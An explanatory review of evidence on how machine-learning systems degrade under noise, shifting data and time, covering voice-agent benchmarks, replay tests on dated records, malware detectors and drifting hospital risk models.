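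Testing people on the same noisy inputs as a model shows how much of the model's loss was avoidable. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice systems with several speakers, measured how much of a background voice's speech could be picked up behind a foreground voice, and varied the difference in volume in seven steps. With the background voice 8 decibels louder than the foreground, people recovered 98.5% of the information and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.5%, so the model missed much that people could hear. With it 8 decibels quieter, both recovered about 15.5%, because the words are practically gone and no better model will recover them. Gemini's failures were also harder to spot at the quiet end, where it acknowledged not catching the words in only 6.2% of its misses, compared with 44.4% at the loud end.

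Error rates on clean audio are a poor guide to which system to buy. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (November 2026), a comparison of dictation systems, found that Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live had similar error rates on English recorded in quiet conditions, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's error rate rose to 34.7%, mostly because of missing words, while GPT-Live's rose only to 8.8%. The confidence interval for that gap is wide, from 10 to 52 points, but even a 10-point gap would matter to anyone dictating in a shared office.

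Noise can also reverse the ranking of two systems. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared Gemini, listening to the audio directly, with a pipeline that first transcribed the speech with Whisper. On a sentiment test without added noise, Gemini was 2 points more accurate. With a babble of voices as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, 5.6 points below the pipeline's. In *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical speech, however, Whisper was the least robust of four systems. Its error rose by up to 9.7 points under Gaussian noise, while Gemini stayed fairly stable. The two studies used different tasks and noises, so their results don't contradict each other, but they rule out any simple ranking of systems by robustness.

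Errors in hearing can turn into errors in action when the system is an agent that takes phone calls. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, ran 14 voice agents through simulated calls to an electricity company, each with two to four requests. The background sound made an enormous difference:

| Background | Calls completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
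| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

All three sounds had the same nominal loudness, about 25 decibels below normal speech, so volume doesn't explain the differences. Each row covers roughly a thousand calls, so the small advantage of street noise over silence could be due to chance. Television hurt performance because it contained speech. In the logs, agents answered the broadcast as if the caller had spoken, or cut off their own replies. This is the spoken equivalent of irrelevant text in a prompt. Nine of the 14 agents completed fewer than 5% of the television calls. Settings explain some of this, since Meyer and colleagues ran at least two of the agents without using the noise reduction available for them. The tasks were also not identical across backgrounds. Neither factor seems likely to account for a drop of 30 points.

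Other voice benchmarks show smaller losses, but they combine noise with other changes. In *τ-Voice* (2026), the best voice agent completed 51% of tasks with studio-quality audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same kind of tasks in text, and for most providers, task completion fell more from text to clean speech than from clean to realistic audio. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), accents combined with background noise reduced task completion by 14.6 and 18.3 points in two speech pipelines and by a statistically insignificant 4.5 points in a third.

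### Typing errors

Text models have a reputation for tolerating noise better, which seems justified for simple tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested three families of open models on five multilingual tasks with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Quality fell steadily as the typo rate rose on every type of task, but much more on reasoning than on classification. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 40% with clean text to about 27% at the highest rate. A film review's verdict is usually still clear when a word is misspelt, whereas a solution with several steps can fail at any of them. Of the three typo rates, 10% is the closest to real use.

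*LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, but showed no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The paper attributes the difference to GPQA's difficulty, since specialist knowledge matters more there than spelling. Another possible explanation is that the models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters. Models of that size score little above guessing on GPQA, so they have little accuracy to lose. The same floor effect probably partly explains why accuracy changed little on MMMU-Pro, where the vision models started at 31% to 42%.

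These models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of their losses is weak evidence about the leading systems. The difference between tasks is more likely to appear in those systems too, because it follows from how many words an answer depends on.

### Repeated questions and close variants

A noise test compares a model's answers to clean and corrupted inputs, so it relies on the answers to clean inputs being stable. Language models often give inconsistent answers even without added noise, and may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

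*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this instability in 18 models with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a photograph. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When models got credit only for being right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five got every family right at least once in four tries, so their failures come more from inconsistency than from a missing ability. For weaker models, the gap between being right at least once and being right consistently reached 80 points.

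Compounding explains part of this result. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The 85.8% figure is therefore not evidence of special fragility on top of a 3% error rate. The compounding still affects users, and an automated process with four such steps would fail about as often.

The choice of questions also lowers the scores. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had to get each seed question wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only questions where a wrong answer would look absurd. The exam therefore shows that the best models still make such mistakes and that 73% of wrong answers were in visual perception, but it does not measure how often these mistakes happen on everyday questions.

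The wording of a prompt can affect a model's error rate more than noise does. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten paraphrases of an instruction to transcribe speech and output nothing else. The choice of paraphrase barely changed the error rate for English, but for Chinese children's speech the standard deviation of the error rate across the ten paraphrases was 46 points, larger than most of the noise effects above. A noise test that uses a single prompt and a single try per question may be measuring mostly this kind of variation.

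### Artificial noise and natural change

Corrupting a test set takes little effort, while collecting new photographs or recordings from a changed world is slow. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to artificial corruption implies robustness to natural changes, using 204 image models and 213 test conditions. The natural shifts used unmodified images: new photographs collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set, objects in unusual scenes, neighbouring video frames, and pictures chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them.

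Better models do better on nearly everything, so a raw comparison would have made the two kinds of robustness look related. To remove that effect, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the original one, using 78 models with ordinary training. A model's effective robustness is then

ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the original test)

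If ordinary models that score 80% on the original test usually score 68% on the new photographs, a model that scores 80% on the original test and 71% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

For models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and to the new photographs was 0.24, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. The corresponding correlation for robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05. Most techniques that protected models from artificial noise did not improve their robustness to the natural shifts. The main exception was training on far larger and more varied data, but this did not help consistently. One model trained on 300 million images gained about one point of effective robustness, while another trained on the same images gained nothing.

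Later work has qualified this result but not overturned it. In their review *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, Gojić, Vincan and colleagues (2023) say that it is contradicted by DeepAugment, a training method that distorts images by passing them through a randomly altered network, because DeepAugment produced comparable robustness on artificial and real benchmarks. Taori and colleagues had already tested DeepAugment combined with a similar method, and measured 11.2 points of effective robustness on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. But a painting differs from a photograph in texture and style, which is roughly what such distortions change, and the correlation of 0.24 was for new photographs. So artificial noise can predict natural robustness when it resembles the natural change, but an average over many corruptions mostly doesn't.

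The models in that comparison were image classifiers from 2020 and before. Only varied data helped them resist natural shifts, and today's large pretrained models have had much more of it, so they may well do better. Artificial tests are still not a good substitute for tests on real data. In speech, Tay and colleagues had a synthetic voice read the transcripts of real children's recordings. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings, which contained hesitations and unsteady pronunciation that the synthetic speech lacked. This is a single comparison with one model, but the gap is nearly sixfold and is consistent with the image results.

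### From a dose curve to a live system

These experiments can establish that noise causes errors more easily than records from real use can. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) sorted existing recordings in many languages by their estimated noise level and found more errors in the noisier ones. But a noisy recording may also come from a worse microphone or a less formal conversation, and either could raise the error rate. Adding noise to a clean recording rules out those explanations because the microphone and the conversation stay the same. Testing several levels of corruption also gives an engineer a limit to work with, such as the most echo a meeting room can have before transcripts become unreliable. The engineer still has to measure how errors change with the level, because more corruption doesn't always do more damage. In *VLM-RobustBench*, mild glass blur sometimes reduced performance more than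 strong glass blur.

The experiments don't measure how often each kind of noise occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions weighted by their real-world frequency, but their benchmark gives all 15 types and all five severities equal weight, because nobody knows the frequencies. With different weights, the same measurements can give quite different overall results. For example, the voice agents' completion rates were 38.7% in silence and 8.6% with a television on. If 5% of callers have a television on and the rest are in quiet rooms, the agents would complete 37.2% of calls. If 30% do, they would complete 29.7%. Finding out which figure applies requires a count of actual calls.

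Most of these tests apply one corruption at a time, which makes the cause of an error clear, but live inputs can contain several at once. When a caller has a bad line and a television on, speech recognition may lose more or less accuracy than the separate results for each suggest. A benchmark also contains only the corruptions its makers thought of. A bank's fraud filter might pass every test with mistyped amounts and missing fields, then fail when a payment company starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros.

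## Tests that replay deployment on dated records

A replay test trains a model on records up to a chosen date and tests it on later ones, as if it had been deployed on that date. Unlike a noise experiment, a replay includes the real changes in the records, at their original pace, so it is better evidence of how fast a model loses quality without maintenance.

### How models aged on 32 datasets

The most often repeated result of this kind comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). They collected 32 datasets: 2 on the next day's weather in Basel (temperature and humidity), 4 on examination delays at hospital outpatient facilities, 15 on departure delays at US airports, and 11 on the next day's closing price of a US stock. They applied four standard kinds of model to each dataset: ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights),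 a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Every simulation picked a random deployment date t₀ and a random model age dT, which is the time since the model was last trained on current data. It trained the model on the year of records before t₀ and measured the mean squared error (MSE) twice, on test data from the time of training and on test data from dT days later. The outcome was the relative error:

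E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A value of 1 means the error has not changed, and a value of 2 means it has doubled. Vela and colleagues plotted the 20,000 values against model age and drew lines for the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

The clouds had several shapes. In some pairs the error rose gradually, no faster than linearly, and occasionally an older model did better than a younger one for a while. In others the error stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Sometimes the median error stayed moderate while the gap between the percentiles widened, so the typical model still did acceptably but the performance of any particular one was hard to predict. Errors in one airport dataset and one hospital dataset rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, although the raw data had no visible seasons and the predictions usually looked less than an hour ahead. A neural network for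 the weather had stronger seasonal swings and higher error peaks when it trained on three months of data instead of a year, which makes sense because three months cover only about one season.

In a few pairs, the errors clustered around several values. Vela and colleagues call these clusters "strange attractors", a term from chaos theory. The term seems premature because a dataset with a few distinct periods would also produce clusters.

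On the same weather data, with the same choices of training and test periods, ridge regression stayed accurate for several years, while a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply. The data drifted equally for both models, so the amount of drift cannot explain why only one failed.

### The figure of 91%

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs (116 or 117 pairs). Two companies that sell monitoring software soon applied the figure to machine learning models in general, in NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) and Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*.

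The experiment can't support that statement, because the datasets are not a random sample of deployed systems. Airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 datasets, and so 104 of the 128 pairs. US airports share storms, airlines and holidays, and large US stocks tend to rise and fall together. Each dataset also counts four times, once per model. If all the pairs within an industry behaved alike, the experiment would provide only four separate cases, one per industry.

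Some of the failures may be nearly inevitable. A random forest predicts an average of answers from its training data, so it can never forecast a price above the highest one in its training year. If a stock keeps rising, the forecasts will eventually be too low. A developer would normally avoid this by predicting the change in price.

What counts as degradation is also unclear, because the paper gives no threshold. In a separate analysis, Vela and colleagues treat a model as accurate until its squared error doubles, but the effect of a doubling depends on how accurate the model was at first. They kept only pairs in which the model initially explained between 70% and 90% of the variance in the answers. If the variance in the answers stays the same, doubling the error lowers the share explained from 90% to 80%, which many users would accept, or from 70% to 40%, which few would.

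Other choices probably made the figure too low. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with gaps, missing values or abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, all of which occur in live systems. But nobody updated the models during the simulations, while many real systems are retrained regularly. So the 91% describes frozen regression models on four kinds of orderly time series. It is decent evidence that such models usually get worse, but it can't be used to estimate what share of deployed models do.

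### Whether ageing is separate from drift

Vela and colleagues also claim that ageing is distinct from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. They argue, in part, that training models at random dates minimised the effect of drift in the data. This argument fails because every simulated model still goes through dT days of drift between training and use, even though random dates stop any single calendar year from dominating the results.

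Suppose a quantity rises by 0.01 a day, with random noise of variance 1, and a model always predicts the level on its training date. The model's expected squared error starts at 1. After 100 days the level has risen by 1, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1² = 2. The increase is the same whether the training date fell in 2012 or in 2017, so averaging over training dates does not reduce it.

More generally, a frozen model is a fixed function, and its expected error depends only on that function and the current distribution of the data. If the distribution never changed, the expected error would be the same at every age. A lasting rise in average error therefore requires drift. (Slow wandering around a stable long-run level can also raise the error for a while, because the first test set resembles the end of the training year. But that too is a difference between the earlier data and the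 later data.)

The experiment also did not establish that drift was small. Vela and colleagues chose datasets whose target had no abrupt changes, but the relation between inputs and target can change without abrupt changes in the target.

The size of the drift doesn't determine how much a model's performance drops, because models respond to drift differently. One hospital dataset had a downward trend and serious outliers, yet a model's error on it hardly changed for several years.

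### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a benchmark from five dated datasets with six tasks, covering images, hospital records and text. They trained on the earlier years and tested twice, on held-out examples from those same years and on examples from later years. With ordinary training, the results were:

| Task | Records from | Same years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
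| Gender from a school yearbook photo | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 2008–2019 | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Category of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The six drops average 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, or about 15% of the starting scores. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which is larger than the drop in these results for ordinary training.

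The benchmark can't show how common such drops are, because Yao and colleagues selected datasets on which performance fell substantially and gradually. That rule is sensible for a benchmark meant to compare remedies, but quoting its average drop as a typical rate of decay would repeat the mistake people make with the 91%.

Even in this selected group, quality did not always fall steadily. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, perhaps because hairstyles had again become more like the earlier ones.

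Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods, many of them designed to handle shifts, and none consistently beat ordinary training. For example, one method trains a network to have similar internal features across periods. It raised the AUROC for predicting deaths in hospital from 0.729 to 0.780 but cut accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 42.3%.

If training on successive months moves a model's parameters in a steady direction, extrapolating that movement could predict next month's model. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried this on news, research papers, satellite images and the yearbook photos, and also tried averaging past models. Neither approach reliably beat using the latest model. When extrapolating, the best step was sometimes backward, toward the older model.

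One of the steepest declines in any replay also came from hospital records. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built imitations of commercial models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and ran them on a decade of records. One network's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than chance. This was the most notable decline among several models, only some of which got worse, so a drop this large is possible but not typical.

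### Language models and later text

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. The usual measure of its errors is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Perplexity varies between months for reasons that have nothing to do with a model's age, such as the length of the articles. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, dealt with this by training two models of the same design on equal amounts of text. One saw only text up to September 2017. The other, the control, also saw text from 2018 and 2019, though not the test documents themselves. They tested both on the same documents from those two years:

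| Source of text | Control | Older text only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (a larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened over the two test years in all three collections. Its average size depends partly on how much of the control's training data came from the test period, which was about 35% in the larger news collection and 6% in the smaller one.

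The older model's predictions worsened most on names and numbers, and they worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. For 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", its perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. Its perplexity was 695 when such a word first occurred in a document, but 76 when the word recurred within the text the model could still see. The model could copy a new word without having learned it, which suggests that supplying current documents along with a question can partly compensate for a model's age.

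On Madaan and colleagues' news data, a model left unchanged from January 2012 ended up with a perplexity about 30% higher than one updated monthly. Most of these models are tiny by current standards, with well under a billion parameters. But Lazaridou and colleagues found that larger models also got worse over time in the same way, and that a smaller model trained on recent data could outperform a model 60% larger that lacked that data.

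Many earlier studies used a weaker design that compared models trained on different years, using a single test period. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that such a comparison can show the value of newer training data but not that any model got worse. Showing that requires testing the same model on several later periods.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, varied both dates. They trained a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of three large web archives, the oldest text dating from 2013, and tested every model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

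ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of how difficult the test year is. Excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was larger when models were tested on years after their training year, as is always the case in deployment, than when they were tested on earlier years.

Thomas and colleagues also ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated benchmarks. On newer material, scores were lower in a test of predicting citations in scientific papers and higher in a test of questions about the news. These results show that a score depends on when the test material was written, but they are not evidence of ageing. The news questions cover 2007 to 2020, and a model released in 2026 had presumably trained on text from all of those years. For anyone choosing a model, recent scores are more useful than a long-run average. Across 19 open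 models and 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all past years did.

Larger and more recent models can still fail badly on material later than their training. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models tell genuine citations from invented ones. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, the rate of false alarms rose by 35 to 62 percentage points on papers from 2024 and 2025. The models apparently treated unfamiliar papers as invented. However, the test assumes that most of the models had not trained on papers from those years, and some of the training dates were inferred.

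Those dates are hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for the points where a model's knowledge of events drops off, found two for Claude Sonnet 4, in February 2023 and December 2024. The model's maker gives January 2025 as the cut-off. Knowledge of recent events seems to decline in stages, so a language model has no single date from which to measure its age.

A model's score can also drop after the cut-off without any change in the world, because the model may have seen the older test questions during training and remembered the answers. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that such drops depend on how the questions are written. Eight leading models showed no decline over 26 months on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, but did decline on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. A known decline on programming problems also disappeared when a language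 model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. Rewording may remove the advantage of remembered phrasing, or it may make the newer problems easier, but in either case the world had not changed in a way that made the later problems harder.

### How random splits leak the future

The standard way to test a model is to set aside a random sample of the records and train on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, for instance, researchers randomly divide the records into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Random splitting lets the model train on records dated later than the test cases, which a deployed model could not do.

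Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on two well-known detectors of Android malware, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malicious. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| How they chose training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
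|---|---|---|
| Random, 10-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of near-copies. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data, so the detector is tested on variants of programs it has already seen. In real use, it also has to catch the first member of a new family, before it has seen any variants. In the middle row, all the malicious apps are older than the harmless ones, so a detector can score well just by recognising an app's age, for example from the Android functions it calls.

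Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. All training apps must be older than all test apps, harmless and malicious test apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test must be realistic. Too much malware can hide the decay. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with random splits and 0.96 in time order. But calling every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test, compared with 0.18 when 10% are malicious.

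Leakage also takes subtler forms. *bioLeak* (2026) gives the example of preparing the data with quantities estimated partly from future records. In economic data, a model trained on some records from a crisis year can already have information about the crisis when it is tested on other records from that year. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) compared forecasts with and without leakage from random splits and same-period inputs, and found especially large gains from leakage in the crisis year 2009.

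Malware is an extreme case, though. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random and time-ordered tests on 14 datasets with genuine dates, using equal amounts of training data. Random splits raised the AUROC by only 0.023 on average, and the effect was positive in 57% of the datasets. An increase that small can still change which model looks best. *TabReD* (2024) found that the lead of XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, shrank when the test data came from a later period.

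### Malware detectors, whose opponents adapt

Weather does not try to fool a forecast, but malware authors rewrite their programs to get past detectors. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extended the replay to about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The results for LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting, were:

| Test apps from | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 | AUROC |
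|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.975 | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.595 | 0.741 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.472 | 0.780 |

Nearly all of the lost quality came from missed malware, and false alarms became rarer. The F1 scores are harder to interpret because Haque and colleagues could not find enough malware for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025, and F1 falls when malware is scarce even if the detector is equally good. Scarcity doesn't lower the share of malware missed in this way. Results also varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of more than 27 points for F1 in both later periods.

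Deliberate evasion may not explain all of the missed malware. For *McNdroid*, a related benchmark, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained on apps from 2013 and measured how far the features of later apps had moved. Harmless apps drifted more than malicious ones, most of all in the structure of their code, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. Judging by the false alarms in the table above, drift in harmless apps did little damage. But malware authors use the new tools too, so some of their apps may have escaped detection by accident. A replay can't separate these accidental misses from deliberate evasion.

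Results did not always get worse over time here either. When Kamol and colleagues combined features from an app's files, behaviour and code structure, LightGBM's F1 was 0.397 for 2016–2017 and 0.479 for 2018–2025. The second figure is higher than the 0.357 for the files alone, but it is somewhat inflated because they reported the best of several ways of combining the features for each period. Someone deploying the detector in 2013 could not have known which way would turn out best.

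Replays can overstate how well language models resist drift, because the models may have been trained on text from the test period. In *Moirae* (2026), a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. A system based on language models, with no training on the task, stayed between about 87% and 92%. But the language models were presumably trained after 2021 on text that included descriptions of malware from the test years, which would have given the system an advantage that no detector could have had in 2017.

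### What a replay leaves out

A replay can measure how much quality a particular model would have lost on a particular stream of records if it had not been updated. It can also compare models and lengths of training history on identical data, at little cost and without risk to anyone. But the results can also reflect changes in how the archive was collected. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest yearly change in the sources of web text in 2017, when the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in two others. Common Crawl, which gathers the pages, had widened its coverage that year, so some of the drift in the records came from the change in collection.

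Archives also contain labels that weren't available at the time. Pendlebury and colleagues took their labels from antivirus programs, whose verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. A detector trained at the end of 2014 would have had to use provisional verdicts on that year's apps, but in the replay it is trained on the settled ones. Both groups of malware researchers who extended the replay to 2025 also discarded apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, although a live detector has to judge these doubtful cases too.

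The largest omission in a replay is the model's effect on its own data. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis under ordinary care. In a replay on old records, 40 of the alarms are correct. In live use, doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the cases, so the new records show only 20 correct alarms. The model's measured precision halves because its alarms helped prevent sepsis. Medical Xpress' *AI predictive models shown to be unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023), which reports on a simulation study, explains that later models trained on such records can perform worse, because high-risk patients who avoid the bad outcome obscure the link between risk and outcome.

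A replay also leaves out how opponents would react to the model. The people who wrote the archived malware were evading the antivirus products of their day, not the detector under test. If that detector had been widely used, they would have tried to evade it, and its quality might have fallen faster than in the replay.

A replay usually begins with clean records, while a live system depends on other software to deliver its inputs. Vela and colleagues used only datasets without missing values. Kamol and colleagues started with about 1.5 million apps and kept 858,859, dropping every app for which any of their analysis tools failed. Some malware is designed to make such tools fail. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, a trojan that scrambles the file describing an Android app so that analysis programs can't read it properly. A live detector would have to decide whether to allow such an app,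 but a replay that drops failed cases might never test the detector on one.

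## Observations of systems in real use

Observing deployed systems captures what a replay leaves out, such as late inputs, staff reactions and failures in other software. But causes are harder to identify because many things change at once.

### Four hospital systems over two years

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicted which inpatients would go to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MR images to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa excluded any system that was retrained or had its alarm thresholds changed during that time.

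Each cell below gives the value at validation before deployment, then in the first six months of use, then in the later months.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
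| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

All four systems got worse on every measure, and all came to overestimate risk. If Kopanitsa calculated the intercept in the usual way, System A's final intercept of −0.36 means patients' true odds of going to intensive care were about 30% lower than predicted. An alarm threshold set before deployment then flags some patients whose true risk is below it.

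Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declined earlier and further than discrimination. Whether it declined further is hard to judge because the two measures have different scales. When Luijken and colleagues simulated noisier inputs, the calibration slope fell by 0.62 and the AUROC by 0.09, a ratio of about 7 to 1. System A's slope fell by 0.30 and its AUROC by 0.04, which is nearly the same ratio, so both falls may reflect a single loss of information. The decline was still detectable earlier in System A's slope, which fell by 0.13 in the first six months, well beyond its margin of error, while the fall of 0.01 in its AUROC could have been chance. System D fits this pattern less well because its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 by then.

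To look for causes, Kopanitsa related each system's calibration slope over time to changes in its patients and its data. For System A, the standardized coefficient for missing inputs was −0.42, meaning that the slope was 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing inputs were one standard deviation higher. The coefficient was −0.35 for late inputs and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for patient demographics. Missing inputs also had coefficients larger in magnitude than demographics in the other three systems. In Systems A and B, missing inputs increased most among recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had yet to complete.

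This is plausible, since a model that receives fewer current measurements has less information for its predictions. But the regressions show only associations. Missing inputs increased over the same months in which calibration declined, and any two quantities with steady trends will look related. A busier hospital might produce both late paperwork and a different mix of patients. The confidence intervals also look too narrow for about two dozen monthly values per system.

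Doctors' responses to the alarms may also have contributed, because each transfer to intensive care they prevent makes the model appear to overestimate risk. Systems A and B, whose outputs prompted staff to act on the wards, did lose the most calibration. However, the share of System A's cases that ended in intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so prevention can explain its overestimates only if patients were also arriving sicker. Kopanitsa did not model this effect.

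The systems are anonymous and all belong to one organisation, so nobody can check whether the same products declined elsewhere. The study is better evidence of how a decline can unfold than of how fast a typical system declines. It also shows why hospitals may notice a decline late, since the correct answers for System C took two to eight weeks to arrive. A missing input, by contrast, is visible as soon as the model runs.

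### When the outcome becomes rarer

A much larger study found a decline with a simpler explanation. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration has used since January 2019 to estimate each veteran's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. They recalculated the score for more than 5 million veterans in each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with the admissions and deaths that had occurred by the following March.

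Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were later admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this added 18,288 false positives. They call the change performance drift and associate it with shifts in 19 of the score's inputs, including clinic visits, telehealth use and laboratory results.

Nearly all of the fall occurred because the outcome became rarer. The share of all veterans who were admitted or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the score placed about 48% of those veterans in its top tenth at both dates. At the later date, they made up about 1.4% of all veterans, and therefore 14% of the top tenth. The fraud filter's alarms also became less reliable because fraud became rarer. This explanation also fits the veterans study's finding that retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted did not reduce the drift.

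The timing weakens the pandemic as an explanation. The outcome rate fell most, from 3.9% to 3.1%, between the 90-day periods ending in March 2019 and March 2020, and most of the second period came before COVID-19 had much effect on US hospitals. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in any measure between 2016 and 2018, but those years came before deployment, so this was a retrospective test.

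Falling event rates can damage calibration more than ranking. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven kinds of model by replaying past records from the whole national system of veterans' hospitals. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but increasingly overestimated risk as events became rarer. For hospital-acquired kidney injury, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports an AUROC of roughly 0.75 throughout, while the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. Random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regression models did.

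The same source describes a more extreme case, EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, starting in 2001. That year, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The predicted risk had gone from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. A likely explanation is that surgeons were operating on riskier patients and getting better results. If so, this was partly concept drift.

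### Systems that held up

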